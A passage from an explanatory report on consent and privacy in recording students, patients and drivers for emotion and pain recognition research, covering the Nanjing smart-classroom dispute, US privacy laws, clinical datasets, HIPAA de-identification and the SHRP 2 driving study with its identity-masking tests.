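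Opt-out consent seems reasonable when the risk is small and a child can easily decline. *Effects of the ACT OUT! Social Issue Theater Program on Social-Emotional Competence* describes a careful version for a theatre programme against bullying. A US ethics committee waived signed permission, and the researchers planned to send parents the full questionnaire at least two weeks ahead. Pupils could also leave any question blank. A pupil being filmed can't hold back part of the recording in the same way, and the face in the video stays identifiable. Opt-in is therefore the better default for recording faces, even though it produces a worse sample.

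### Nanjing University counts raised heads

Many classroom cameras are not used for research, so no ethics committee reviews them and students sign no consent form. In autumn 2026, Nanjing University notified students that a newly upgraded "smart classroom" system would record attendance in certain courses for a week. *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site The Paper, describes the dispute that followed.

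The contract was worth more than 31 million yuan and covered 113 classrooms on one campus. Its tender listed face detection, face recognition, automatic headcounts and a "heads-up rate", the share of students looking up. Some students told reporters that the university had not asked for their consent. One teacher reportedly warned a class that the attendance figures would directly affect students' marks and might even cause them to lose their exam result.

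A leaked screenshot of the system showed 95 of 159 expected students present and a heads-up rate of 92.63%, according to *Translations* (2026), an article from China Digital Times, a site that translates Chinese online commentary. That rate works out to 88 students looking up and seven looking down.

Critics made two main objections. One commentator wrote that such a system needs the consent of staff and students, even if there are good reasons for it. The blogger Ye Kefei argued that head position is a poor measure of attention, because a student with her head down may be studying the textbook while another looks up and daydreams. Students who know that the software counts raised heads will also learn to hold theirs up, Ye argued. This second objection extends the scientific criticism of emotion recognition to posture, and it would apply even if every student had consented.

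The university replied on 4 November in a statement that 中国科技网's *南京大学发布情况说明* (2026) reprints in full. The university denied any link between attendance figures and grades and said it had planned only to trial attendance counts to inform teaching reform. It said the system did not collect faces or perform face recognition in teaching "without authorisation". It also said that it had stopped calculating the heads-up rate because students now learn in more varied ways, and that the screenshot came from its Suzhou campus in May.

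The phrase "without authorisation" in this reply does not rule out face recognition, and the reply does not explain who could authorise it. The statement that the system no longer counts raised heads implies that it used to. The critics, though, had little proof of their most serious fears. A tender lists what a system can do, not how it is used, and the screenshot showed one rate for the whole room, not scores for individual students.

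In *“智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (2026), 全国教育辟谣平台, an official Chinese platform that rebuts rumours about education, defends the university along these lines. It accuses critics of confusing group attendance figures with personal scores, and notes that Chinese law requires separate consent for the use of face data. But it also urges universities to explain, before installing a system, what it does, whether it uses biometric data and what alternatives exist.

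Several universities besides Nanjing have brought in similar systems, according to *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Caixin. Some measure how many front seats are full.

In Madrid, eight of the 46 solo speakers refused to be filmed and still gave their talks. A Nanjing student who objected, however, could avoid the camera only by missing the lecture, and the system was meant to count absences.

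### Is school consent ever meaningful?

Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, argued in December 2026 that such consent is rarely meaningful. According to its *Consent in Schools*, schools struggle to meet the usual conditions for consent. The group's strongest argument is that families cannot easily refuse, because schooling is compulsory in most countries. Other schools nearby may use the same technology, charge fees or lack support for a disabled child, and home schooling requires time and money that many parents do not have.

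Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* describes a planned attendance system in the Indian state of Karnataka that would cover more than 52,000 schools and connect to the database for free midday meals. Parents who refuse the scan may therefore put their child's free lunch at risk. In Serbia, investigators learned only from searching purchasing records that schools had cameras capable of face recognition. The group adds that teachers may accept surveillance of themselves for fear of losing their jobs.

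Most of these examples involve face recognition for attendance or entry, and fewer involve emotion inference. The argument about power applies to both, but it is weaker against a voluntary study. A pupil can decline to join a study without changing schools, as long as the lesson continues as normal and an equally good seat is outside the camera's view. The argument is stronger when the class can only be recorded as a whole, or when the school has bought the system before asking for permission.

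In its defence, Nanjing University argued that smart classrooms are already widespread and that students benefit from replaying lectures. The rumour platform proposed better communication. Neither response addresses the objection about choice. A student may fully understand a system and still be unable to avoid it, and a university can record a lecturer for replay without counting how many students look up.

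Supporters of classroom research reply more convincingly that strict consent rules exclude children and produce misleading findings. The participation figures support this, but they help justify only research that students can really refuse, and do little to justify compulsory monitoring. Privacy International also points out that consent alone is not enough, because European data protection law requires data minimisation even when people agree. The EU has gone further and banned most emotion inference in education.

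### What US law covers for pupils

The United States has no such federal ban. Three federal privacy laws deal specifically with pupils or children, and each covers only part of a recording study.

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FERPA (Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act) | Schools and colleges with federal education funding generally need written consent before disclosing identifiable education records | The act of filming; some studies carried out on a school's behalf |
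| PPRA (Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment) | Schools need a parent's written consent before requiring a pupil to take a federally funded survey, analysis or evaluation that reveals sensitive matters, including psychological problems | Most university students; voluntary studies, for which parents may get only notice and a chance to opt out |
| COPPA (Children's Online Privacy Protection Act) | Commercial online services need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13 | Teenagers; most universities and other non-profit bodies |

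FERPA gives the right of consent to parents until the student turns 18 or enters college. A video counts as an education record if it relates directly to a student and the school keeps it. FERPA therefore applies when a school films lessons and passes the footage to a university, but usually not when the university's own researchers film the lesson and the school never holds the files. Schools may share records without consent for studies done on their behalf to improve instruction, which could include research on software that detects confusion. The school and the researchers must then have a written agreement that limits use of the records and requires the researchers to destroy them afterwards.

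The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) comes closest to addressing affect recognition because it protects information about a pupil's mental state, though Congress wrote it with questionnaires in mind. A camera that flags signs of depression could count as an "analysis" or "evaluation" that reveals a psychological problem, but one that flags boredom probably would not. To be safe, schools can treat any inference about distress as covered by the law.

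The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule already treated video and audio of a child as personal information, and it now also covers biometric identifiers such as face templates and voiceprints. Companies need separate consent for most disclosures to third parties and may not keep children's data indefinitely. An engagement score is not a biometric identifier by itself, because the new category covers data that can identify a child. The Commission has long allowed schools to consent in place of parents when a company uses the data only for education, so the decision to record may be made by the school rather than by the student or parent.

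Several US privacy laws can fail to cover the same recording. Suppose a university team films volunteers aged 13 and 14 to train a boredom detector and stores the footage itself. FERPA does not cover the footage because the school never holds it, and COPPA does not apply because the pupils are over 12 and the university is a non-profit. PPRA probably does not cover boredom. The Common Rule still applies if the research has federal support, but it exempts some studies of normal teaching practices in ordinary classrooms. Whether those pupils can refuse may then depend on the university's own ethics policy and the school's conditions for letting the team in.

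## Can patients consent to having their distress or pain recorded?

Many patients can consent, as long as they understand that the recording is for research and their care does not depend on whether they agree. Illness or age leaves others unable to make the decision. These are often the patients who would gain most from automatic monitoring, such as newborns and people with advanced dementia, because they cannot describe their own pain.

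### Asking people who need care

Refusing can be harder for a patient than for a student, because the patient may need help from the person who asks. Someone who has waited months for a pain clinic appointment may agree to be filmed to stay on good terms with the staff, even if nobody there would hold a refusal against them. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, therefore advises that someone outside the treatment relationship should seek consent when a patient depends on the doctor running the study. A research assistant could do this for most affect recordings, although a visible sensor still shows who agreed, on a ward as in a classroom.

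Patients may also believe a study is part of their treatment. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his co-authors named this the "therapeutic misconception" in 1982, after finding that people in psychiatric studies often assumed researchers had chosen their treatment for their benefit. In a recording study, the more likely mistake is to think someone is monitoring the recordings live. Someone who wears a wristband for research on panic attacks may expect a call when their heart races, and someone who mentions suicidal thoughts in a recorded interview may feel they have told a doctor. If the team analyses the data a year later, nobody will respond. The consent form should explain who will look at the recordings, how soon, and what they will do if they notice someone in danger.

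### When illness affects the decision

Capacity is a person's ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Assessors usually look for the ability to understand the facts, appreciate that they apply to oneself, weigh the options and express a choice. For a face video, the patient should be able to explain that other laboratories may watch the footage, realise that the face on the screen will be their own, and give some reason for agreeing or refusing. A diagnosis alone does not determine capacity, and someone who can no longer manage their finances may still be able to decide about a ten-minute recording.

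People with dementia can often follow an explanation but may not remember it at the next session. During a psychotic episode, a person may see the camera as proof of a plot, then discuss the same study sensibly a few weeks later. People with severe depression can usually understand the explanation but may not care what happens to them, so a patient might agree to release a video and regret it after recovering. Infants have no capacity to consent.

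Distress also makes consent difficult, since a patient having a panic attack cannot properly consider a form. Researchers can ask beforehand, when the patient does not know what the camera will record, or afterwards, when the recording already exists. The shoulder pain study largely avoided this problem, because participants signed consent forms before the tests and could stop the movement that hurt. A team that films unplanned distress could first ask for permission to record and then, once the patient has recovered, for permission to keep the recording.

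### Proxies, assent and asking again

When a patient lacks capacity, a proxy such as a relative or guardian may give permission. The proxy should choose what the patient would have chosen or, if nobody knows, what is best for the patient. Families sometimes talk about surgery or life support, so a proxy may know the patient's wishes on those, but few people have told their relatives whether strangers may study a video of them crying out in a care home. Relatives may also agree because they hope for better treatment or do not want to annoy the patient's carers.

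Assent brings the patient's own view back into the decision. If a man with dementia keeps pulling off a wristband, he has refused, even if his daughter signed the consent form, and the Declaration of Helsinki asks researchers to respect that. But he cannot pull off a ceiling camera, and he cannot object to it if he does not know it is there. Assent does not work at all with infants, because crying, which would normally count as a refusal, is the behaviour that researchers studying newborn pain want to film.

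Asking for consent again helps when a patient's capacity changes. A team can ask someone with early dementia about later recordings while that person can still decide, or ask a patient who has recovered from psychosis to confirm an earlier agreement. But asking again does not retrieve copies that other laboratories already hold. One dataset in the survey by Liu and colleagues contains 11,000 facial images of 106 newborns, labelled as pain or no pain. Researchers published it in 2020, so the images will have been available for training models for up to 18 years by the time all of these children are adults in 2038.

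If researchers leave out everyone who cannot consent, their models will learn only from people who can. Lucey and colleagues suggested intensive care as a promising place for automatic pain detection, yet the videos they shared show 25 people who were well enough to lift an arm on request. A model trained on those videos may fail on a sedated patient whose breathing tube hides part of the face.

The Declaration of Helsinki allows research on people who cannot consent, without direct benefit to them, only if it aims to help the group they belong to, cannot be done with people who can consent, and involves minimal risk and burden. Filming a baby during a blood test that the baby needs anyway could meet these conditions, but putting the footage online for anyone to download would add a risk that is not necessary for the research.

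### What patients and caregivers think of constant monitoring

Newer systems would collect data from patients at home through phones and wristbands. *Ethical considerations for integrating multimodal computer perception and neurotechnology* (Hurley, Sonig and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 66 people about using such systems in care: 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17, 20 caregivers, 12 clinicians, 12 developers and two people who were both clinicians and developers. The adolescents and caregivers came from a related study that was testing such tools in the clinic. Before the interview, they watched a short explanatory video, and the interviewer paused it after each concept to check that they understood. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes, and at least two researchers coded each transcript for themes.

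| Concern | Adolescents (20) | Caregivers (20) | Clinicians (12) | Developers (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring is invasive | 16 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Data may leak or serve other uses | 11 | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| Patients may be too little or too much aware of monitoring | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The numbers are counts of people who raised a concern in conversation, so people not counted in a row may still share that concern. Developers mentioned invasiveness about half as often as adolescents did. The adolescents had already joined a monitoring study, so they were probably more comfortable with sensors than most young patients. Nine of the 20 had no clinical diagnosis, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who are severely ill.

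One of the clinician-developers pointed out that patients under constant monitoring consent before they can know which events, including stressful ones, the sensors will capture: "you don't yet know what you're consenting to have sort of recorded". A caregiver objected to a system detecting her emotions because it could reveal that she and her husband had argued the night before, which she might not want anyone to know. Relatives who agree to monitoring at home therefore risk their own privacy too.

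Other respondents expected monitoring to change the relationship between patient and clinician. One clinician wondered whether patients would still choose what to share in therapy if they believed the clinician would find out anyway. An adolescent worried that she would start putting on an act for the devices and might have to hide a feeling from herself.

This makes repeated consent difficult. If an app regularly reminds patients that it is recording, they stay informed, but they may become preoccupied with the recording or mask their feelings. Hurley and colleagues think this could harm people with conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may already suppress thoughts or emotions, and it would make the data less accurate. If the app doesn't remind them, patients may forget about it and reveal things they would have kept private.

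A pause button would help with both problems. One adolescent wanted to be able to go "off the grid for a little while", and pausing lets patients decide about recording once they know what is at stake. But clinicians can tell from the gap in the data that something happened. Patients would need to be able to pause often and for trivial reasons, so that clinicians could infer little from a gap.

The benefits respondents named were mostly hopes. One developer said current methods detect bipolar disorder with at most 70% accuracy, too low to change a psychiatrist's decision, but expected that combining eye scans, EEG and blood tests could raise it to the high nineties. Another thought cheaper brain imaging would be a remarkable source of information. A clinician expected more treatment to rely on implants that both record and stimulate the brain, but opposed using brain recordings as a criterion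 for psychiatric diagnosis. Some caregivers accepted limited tracking to keep a child safe. Hurley and colleagues add that these tools might one day help people who cannot express what they feel. For now, a consent form should present such benefits as research aims, because patients who read them as promises may agree for the wrong reason.

### Two permissions on a Korean ward

Hospitals already monitor some patients by camera as part of ordinary care, which raises the question of whether patients who agree to monitoring have also agreed to research. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer and blood disease ward in Chuncheon, South Korea, where the hospital put ceiling cameras in the eight shared rooms in 2022. The software estimates each patient's posture, not their emotions, and alerts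 the nurses if someone is on the floor, squatting or bending at the waist.

Patients gave their first permission at admission. The hospital told them about the purpose of the cameras, the use of the data and the safeguards, and they consented in writing to monitoring. The cameras were visible and recorded no sound, and the bathrooms had no cameras. The software blurred the images, and the hospital deleted the video after one day.

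The second permission was for research. The team compared 3,002 admissions from before the cameras with 3,002 from afterwards and counted 20 falls before and 17 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital's ethics committee approved the study, and the team did not need new consent because it analysed only existing data. That seems reasonable, because the researchers used medical records rather than video, and contacting thousands of former patients, some of whom had probably died, would have been a burden and done little to protect them.

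The consent at admission is harder to judge. A person who has just arrived for cancer treatment may sign whatever the hospital puts in front of them. Single rooms had no cameras, but patients may not have been able to get or afford one. Consent to fall detection also doesn't cover using the same cameras to detect pain or distress, so the hospital would need to ask patients again if it upgraded the software to do this. The EU AI Act would not necessarily prevent such an upgrade in Europe, since its ban on emotion recognition at work and in education exempts medical uses.

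### What clinical datasets release

Consent to recording matters most when other researchers can obtain the data. Three well-known datasets handle this differently.

| Dataset | What outside researchers receive | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster (shoulder pain) | Face videos of 25 people, with pain ratings | Researchers studying pain expression or its assessment, for non-commercial purposes |
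| DAIC-WOZ (interviews about depression and other distress) | Voice recordings, transcripts and measurements of the face | Academics and other non-profit researchers |
| Bridge2AI-Voice (adult patients and controls) | Measurements derived from the voice, diagnoses and questionnaires | Credentialed users who sign an agreement |

Lucey and colleagues argue that the shoulder pain participants' consent covers computer vision research, because the software models how a person recognises pain in a face. The consent terms mentioned pain detection, but some participants may have expected a trained nurse to do it rather than a machine.

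*The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) introduced the larger collection to which DAIC-WOZ belongs. DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews, averaging 16 minutes, in which an animated character called Ellie asks the questions while a person in another room controls her. The aim was to build a computer interviewer that could detect signs of mental illness, so a participant could easily mistake the session for a clinical assessment.

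The files described in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database* include no video. Researchers instead receive the positions of 68 points on the face, gaze and head movements, the participant's voice with identifying words silenced, and, for many participants, a depression score. According to the institute's *DAIC-WOZ Database* page, the institute can share the data only with academics and other non-profit researchers because of "consent constraints".

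The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement*, which covers an extended version of the interviews, forbids commercial use and redistribution and requires publications to protect participants' identities. It does not forbid recipients from trying to identify participants privately, or require them to delete a participant's files if that person withdraws.

*Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and more cautious project that recorded 1,370 people at five sites in the United States and Canada, including patients with depression, Parkinson's disease and voice disorders. Investigators screened patients before appointments at specialist clinics, then asked eligible patients to consent to both data collection and sharing. The main release contains features such as pitch and loudness instead of audio. For free speech,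 in which patients choose their own words, it also leaves out transcripts and any features that could capture what they said. Researchers who want the original audio need their institution's approval. PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse* (2026) describes a separate children's dataset with the same restriction on audio, open only to non-commercial research.

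Capacity to consent matters for this dataset because some participants have cognitive impairment. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* reports 73 dementia cases in an earlier version. Many people with mild impairment can consent to a voice recording, but Bensoussan and colleagues do not explain in their account of the release how clinics checked capacity, or whether relatives ever decided for participants. A note on who gave permission for each participant would help future users.

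The dataset also shows how withdrawal can work after release. The 2026 version leaves out 19 people from the previous one. Some may have changed their consent or data-sharing status, while others had become ineligible or had no recordings that passed a new quality check. An earlier agreement, PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement*, required users to destroy the data immediately if the provider asked. That clause gives the team a way to act on a withdrawal, which the extended DAIC terms lack. Deleting the old version is as important as publishing the new one, because participants keep the same code across versions and anyone with both copies can work out which 19 people are missing.

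Patients can also consent separately to a study and to further use of their data. In *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*, 837 participants agreed to further non-commercial use of their data. The researchers published these participants' test scores and speech measurements, and will share the audio only within a scientific collaboration. Participants who did not agree could still contribute to the original study.

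### What HIPAA requires in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits how US health care providers, insurers and their contractors use and disclose identifiable health information. It does not cover everyone who records patients. For example, it may not apply to a university laboratory that recruits people with depression through advertisements and never handles clinic records.

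A hospital can share identifiable recordings if the patient authorises it in writing. Otherwise, it can remove enough information for the data to count as de-identified. Guidance from the US health department, HHS, describes two ways to do this.

Under the first method, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, addresses, phone numbers, medical record numbers, and dates more precise than a year, such as the date of admission. It also removes "full-face photographs and any comparable images" and biometric identifiers such as voice prints. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

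The second, Expert Determination, requires a person with suitable statistical expertise to conclude that there is only a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone, and to document the analysis. The expert can consider other available information, so this route suits unusual data better than a fixed list does.

A video in which a patient's face is visible cannot pass Safe Harbor, and an expert would struggle to call the risk of identification very small. A clinic that wants to share such videos therefore needs the patients' authorisation. Voices are less clear. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers includes voice prints, which are measurements that can distinguish one speaker from another, but does not name plain recordings. However, a recording can be used to calculate a voice print, and the list ends with a general category for any other unique identifying characteristic.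 The Bridge2AI team removed the Safe Harbor identifiers and also withheld the measurements that best distinguish speakers. Facial measurements raise a similar question. *FacePsy* (Islam and Bae, 2024) describes a system for studying depression that extracts these measurements on the patient's phone and then discards the images. It is unclear from the list whether a detailed map of someone's face is "comparable" to a photograph.

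HHS accepts that some risk of identification remains with either method. Once data qualify as de-identified, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts how anyone uses or shares them. De-identification covers identifiers but not emotion inferences, so a file may still contain a depression score or a note that the patient seemed distressed. Patients who believe that HIPAA protects all their health information may not realise that this protection ends once the hospital de-identifies a record.

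### When therapy records leak

De-identification also doesn't protect the original files, which clinics must keep linked to patients' names. A hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients, including therapists' session notes, from Vastaamo, a private company that ran psychotherapy centres in Finland. The hacker tried to extort the company in October 2020, published some patients' records online, then emailed patients to demand about €200 each to keep their notes private. Vastaamo went bankrupt in 2021. A Finnish district court convicted a man of the crimes in 2024 and sentenced him to more than six years in prison.

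Patients had not agreed to any release, and no consent form could have prevented the theft. Deleting notes that the clinic no longer needed would have reduced the damage. The stolen files were therapists' written summaries of what patients said. Video or audio of the same sessions would have exposed patients' faces or voices as well, and patients could not have dismissed the recordings as a therapist's misunderstanding.

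## What is different about recording drivers?

A camera in a classroom or clinic usually films one lesson or appointment. A camera in a car can film every trip for months, whoever is driving, and can record a driver crying after an argument or turning in at a hospital. This makes it harder to get consent from everyone in the footage. Monitoring drivers can also protect other people on the road, so it is easier to argue that safety should come before consent.

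### Simulators, volunteers' cars and company cameras

Much depends on who installed the camera and why.

| Situation | Who agrees | Who may be filmed without agreeing | What happens to unneeded footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer in a simulator | The volunteer | Usually nobody | There is little, because sessions are short and scripted |
| Volunteer whose own car carries cameras for months | The volunteer, the car's owner and any other drivers who sign | Passengers, occasional drivers, people in the street | Researchers keep most of it for later studies |
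| Driver monitored by an employer or carmaker | The driver, often as a condition of the job or by tapping a screen | Passengers, people who borrow or rent the car, people in the street | It depends on company policy and local law |

Simulators raise the fewest problems. The volunteer knows when the camera is on, and researchers can study drowsiness without endangering anyone. The *Database to Enable Facial Analysis for Driving Studies (DEFADS)* (2022) contains recordings of 77 people performing scripted driving activities in a similarly controlled setting, and other researchers could use it under licence. But people following a script may not behave as they do on the way home from a night shift, so researchers also want footage from real roads.

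### What SHRP 2 recorded

In naturalistic driving studies, researchers fit cameras to people's own cars and ask them to drive as usual. The largest such study of its time was part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) in the US, and ran from 2010 to 2013 around six sites, from Seattle to Tampa. In *Identification of Consented Driver Trips in the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study*, McClafferty, Perez and Hankey (2015) count 3,546 consenting drivers in 3,353 vehicles.

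Cameras filmed each driver's face and hands and the road ahead and behind. Sensors logged speed, braking and location, and one tested the cabin air for alcohol. According to the National Academies' *Participant Consent Form for Primary Driver, Variable Enrollment Period*, the equipment recorded sound only if the driver pressed a button after an incident, and then for 30 seconds. The form also describes a camera that took occasional snapshots of the cabin, permanently blurred so that researchers could count passengers and check seatbelts without recognising anyone.

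People who took part for four to seven months earned between $200 and $294. They gave broad consent to road safety research and other studies for up to 30 years, subject to review by an ethics committee. They could leave at any time, but the team kept whatever it had already recorded.

Participants also took a legal risk, because the cameras could film them speeding or driving drunk. The researchers held a federal Certificate of Confidentiality, which let them refuse a court's demand for identifying information. They could still report habitual drunk driving themselves. They also could not use the certificate to withhold data from an employer or insurer who had the participant's written consent, and a professional driver might find it hard to refuse an employer's request for that consent. The form also asked participants to keep their participation secret, since talking about it could make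 it easier to use their data against them in court.

### Filming people in order to delete them

Other people drive a volunteer's car too. SHRP 2 asked regular adult drivers in the household to sign their own form, and promised to delete the data from every trip made by anyone who had not signed. The National Academies' form for these drivers stated that the car's owner had already allowed the recording equipment to be installed. Drivers could refuse to let researchers keep their footage, but the only way to avoid being filmed was not to drive the car.

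The team first had to find the trips to delete. It had planned to use face recognition software, but poor lighting and low resolution kept the software from reaching the required 99% reliability. More than 175 part-time staff therefore compared snapshots from 6.48 million trips with photographs of consenting drivers, which took about 35,000 hours over three years.

The researchers matched 85% of the trips to a consenting driver. Another 724,669 trips, or 11%, had an unknown driver or fell outside the period of consent. To honour a refusal, a stranger therefore had to look at the person who had refused. The 11% share was probably not unusual. In an earlier study around Washington, D.C., 299 people other than the 108 main participants also made 11% of the trips.

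The team also set aside 12,548 trips in which the driver changed partway, in case someone later wanted to extract the parts recorded with consent. If one of those drivers had not signed, keeping the file seems to conflict with the promise to delete the whole trip.

### Who can watch the face videos

According to the Transportation Research Board's *SHRP 2 Safety Data, Update 6*, face video and complete GPS traces had to stay inside a "secure data enclave". At the time, the only enclave was a set of rooms at Virginia Tech, and visitors could not copy or remove data. Researchers also needed a licence and approval from their own ethics committee. The original recordings must be destroyed 30 to 40 years after collection ended, depending on the type of data, so some may be kept longer than the 30 years of reuse that participants read about.

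This protects participants better than sending out copies, as is done with the shoulder pain and depression datasets, but it excludes researchers who cannot afford the trip. The US Federal Highway Administration therefore funded teams at Carnegie Mellon University and SRI International to develop masking software. According to the US Department of Transportation, the software was meant to hide the face irreversibly while keeping the points needed to track expression.

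### Can a mask hide the face and keep the expression?

Orsten-Hooge, Baragchizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Automated Identity Masking (AIM) Methods with Human Perception*, tested eight masks. Students at a Texas university studied photographs of about 20 drivers, then watched five-second videos of 41 drivers and marked the ones they recognised. The team scored them with a standard measure of recognition:

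d′ = z(share of studied drivers recognised) − z(share of new drivers wrongly "recognised")

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and someone who says yes to 69% of studied drivers and 31% of new ones scores about 1. The team also had a face recognition network match the masked videos to the photographs and to the unmasked versions of the same videos. Its score is the chance that it rates a true match as more similar than a false one, so 0.5 means guessing. The table shows four of the masks.

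| Mask | People (d′) | Network, from photographs | Network, from the same video unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.99 | – |
| Generic avatar that copies gaze and mouth movements | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Edge drawing (Canny filter) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Edge drawing (Scharr filter) | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Transfer of facial movements to another face | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

With the last mask, people could barely recognize anyone, but the network still could. If recognition follows a normal distribution, people's d′ of 0.32 equals about 0.59 on the network's scale, well below the network's 0.85. The 0.85 roughly reflects the situation of an attacker with an ordinary photograph. The 0.99 may overstate the network's ability, because both versions of a video share the same lighting and head movements.

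An earlier test, *Evaluation of Automated Identity Masking Method (AIM) in Naturalistic Driving Study (NDS)* (2017), found that the same transfer method preserved facial actions better than edge detection. So the mask that looked more useful for studying expression gave weaker protection against software. The avatar may avoid this trade-off, but Orsten-Hooge and colleagues did not test how much expression it preserved, and producing it took about three and a half minutes of computing per minute of video.

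Just inverting the colours of the Scharr drawing raised the network's score from 0.52 to 0.79. The test conditions also favoured the masks, because the team chose videos with little head movement and cropped hair and ears out of the photographs. Face recognition has improved since 2019.

Rachow, Karnowski and O'Toole (2023), in *Identity masking effectiveness and gesture recognition*, found that edge drawings did not fully hide drivers' identities. When viewers knew that one of two faces was the driver, they picked the right one more often than chance. Viewers could usually tell whether a masked driver was looking left, right or down. With ten people per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy, and the researchers did not ask anyone to judge emotion. Edge drawings may therefore suit research on where drivers look, but there is little reason yet to trust them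 for research on emotion.

Newer software hides a driver's identity by swapping in another face. Thapa, Cook and Sarkar (2023), in *Face De-identification of Drivers from NDS Data*, tested this on more than 115,000 video frames and found that it preserved head angle, mouth movement and eye closure, a common sign of drowsiness, even when the new face was computer-generated. They still recommend ethics review and a data use licence. The later paper *A deep dive into enhancing sharing of naturalistic driving data* (2025) adds human evaluators and advises spot checks wherever the error measures change abruptly. If the swap fails for even one frame, the driver's real face could be visible.

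### Identifying drivers without a camera

Driving data can identify people even without video. For *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (2016), Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues recorded the internal sensors of an ordinary car while 15 people drove it in a parking lot and then along a fixed 50-mile route around Seattle (Sophos, *Is driving style the next biometric*, 2016). Software trained on 90% of each person's data from all the sensors identified every driver correctly. With data from the brake pedal alone, it was right 87% of the time (Biometric Update, *Researchers use driving data to accurately identify individuals*), compared with 7% for guessing.

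The software only had to choose among 15 known people in the same car on the same roads. Suppose that the right driver beats any one rival 99.9% of the time, and that these comparisons are independent. The chance of beating every rival is then

chance = 0.999ⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of drivers. This gives 98.6% for 15 drivers but only 3% for the 3,546 in SHRP 2. The method is therefore a poor way to find a stranger in a large dataset, but could easily tell which member of a family was driving. An insurer could use it to penalise parents who lend the car to a teenager.

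Drivers can also be identified without access to the car. *Mobile IMUs Reveal Driver's Identity From Vehicle Turns* (2017) describes a system that uses a phone's motion sensors to detect a turn, then measure the car's sideways acceleration and how quickly it rotates. Its designers report that these measurements differ between drivers but not between car models or routes. Sharing a phone's motion data from a drive could therefore reveal who was driving, even without GPS.

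### What Tesla employees did with customers' footage

Tesla asks owners for permission on the car's touchscreen before collecting their data. Nine former employees told Reuters that groups of employees privately shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022 (*Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars*, The National, 2023). The recordings included a naked man approaching a car and a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla described its recordings as anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made.

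Many of the employees who shared images were data labellers, who marked objects in video to train the driving software. One said that sharing images helped to "break the monotony". Reuters could not obtain the images or establish how common the practice was, and some former employees had seen images shared only for work. The examples come from outward-facing cameras, so they are not evidence that anyone shared videos of drivers' faces. But affect recognition also needs labellers, who would be watching videos of faces.

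SHRP 2 also employed many people to look at recordings, but they signed confidentiality agreements, worked in a restricted laboratory and saw codes instead of names. These precautions would probably have prevented much of what happened at Tesla.

A Tesla owner sued the day after the report (Mollman, 2023, *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations*). US senators Markey and Blumenthal asked whether executives had known in their *Letter to Tesla on vehicle camera recordings*. In October 2023 a judge sent the owner's claim to individual arbitration without deciding whether Tesla had done anything wrong (Scarcella, *US judge says Tesla privacy case belongs in arbitration, not court*). The owner had accepted an arbitration clause when he bought the car online. The judge also held that the owner's one-year-old son, who had agreed to nothing, could not sue separately.

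### Cameras that employers install

Klepper (2026) reports in *It's about safety, not a peep show* that driver-facing cameras are now a standard part of many trucking companies' safety programmes. An employed driver can object, but might lose the job. In Europe, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work does not prevent drowsiness monitoring, because fatigue does not count as an emotion under the Act.

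For US employers, laws on wiretapping, biometrics and notice vary by state, as Scirica (2026) discusses in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a company scans the geometry of someone's face. Some states require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording, so an employer that records sound in the cab may need the passenger's consent as well as the driver's.

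Passengers and bystanders rarely get that choice. Carscoops' *EMT Fired For Disabling Ambulance Cameras She Says Secretly Recorded Patients, Sues* (2026) concerns an ambulance worker who lost her job after switching off the cameras. Law360's *Tech Co.'s 'Mass Surveillance' Tracks U.S. Drivers, Suit Says* reports a claim that the fleet management company Motive secretly used its software to track licence plates. Both allegations are unproven, but they involve people who never agreed to the employer's terms. People who rent a car may also not know it has a camera. In TechSpot's *Woman discovers a hidden AI camera in her rental car* (2026), a customer found one that watched her and gave spoken warnings.

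### How strong is the safety case?

According to the SHRP 2 consent form, drivers were filmed because crashes killed more than 30,000 people a year in the United States and injured two million. The recordings have helped to explain why crashes happen. In 2016 Thomas Dingus and colleagues at Virginia Tech compared 905 SHRP 2 crashes with clips of ordinary driving. Drivers were visibly angry, sad or agitated in about 0.2% of ordinary driving, but crash risk was roughly ten times higher when they were. Distraction only doubled the risk, but drivers were distracted about half the time.

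To estimate how many crashes each state accounts for, let p be the share of driving time spent in it and r the increase in risk:

share of crashes = p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1))

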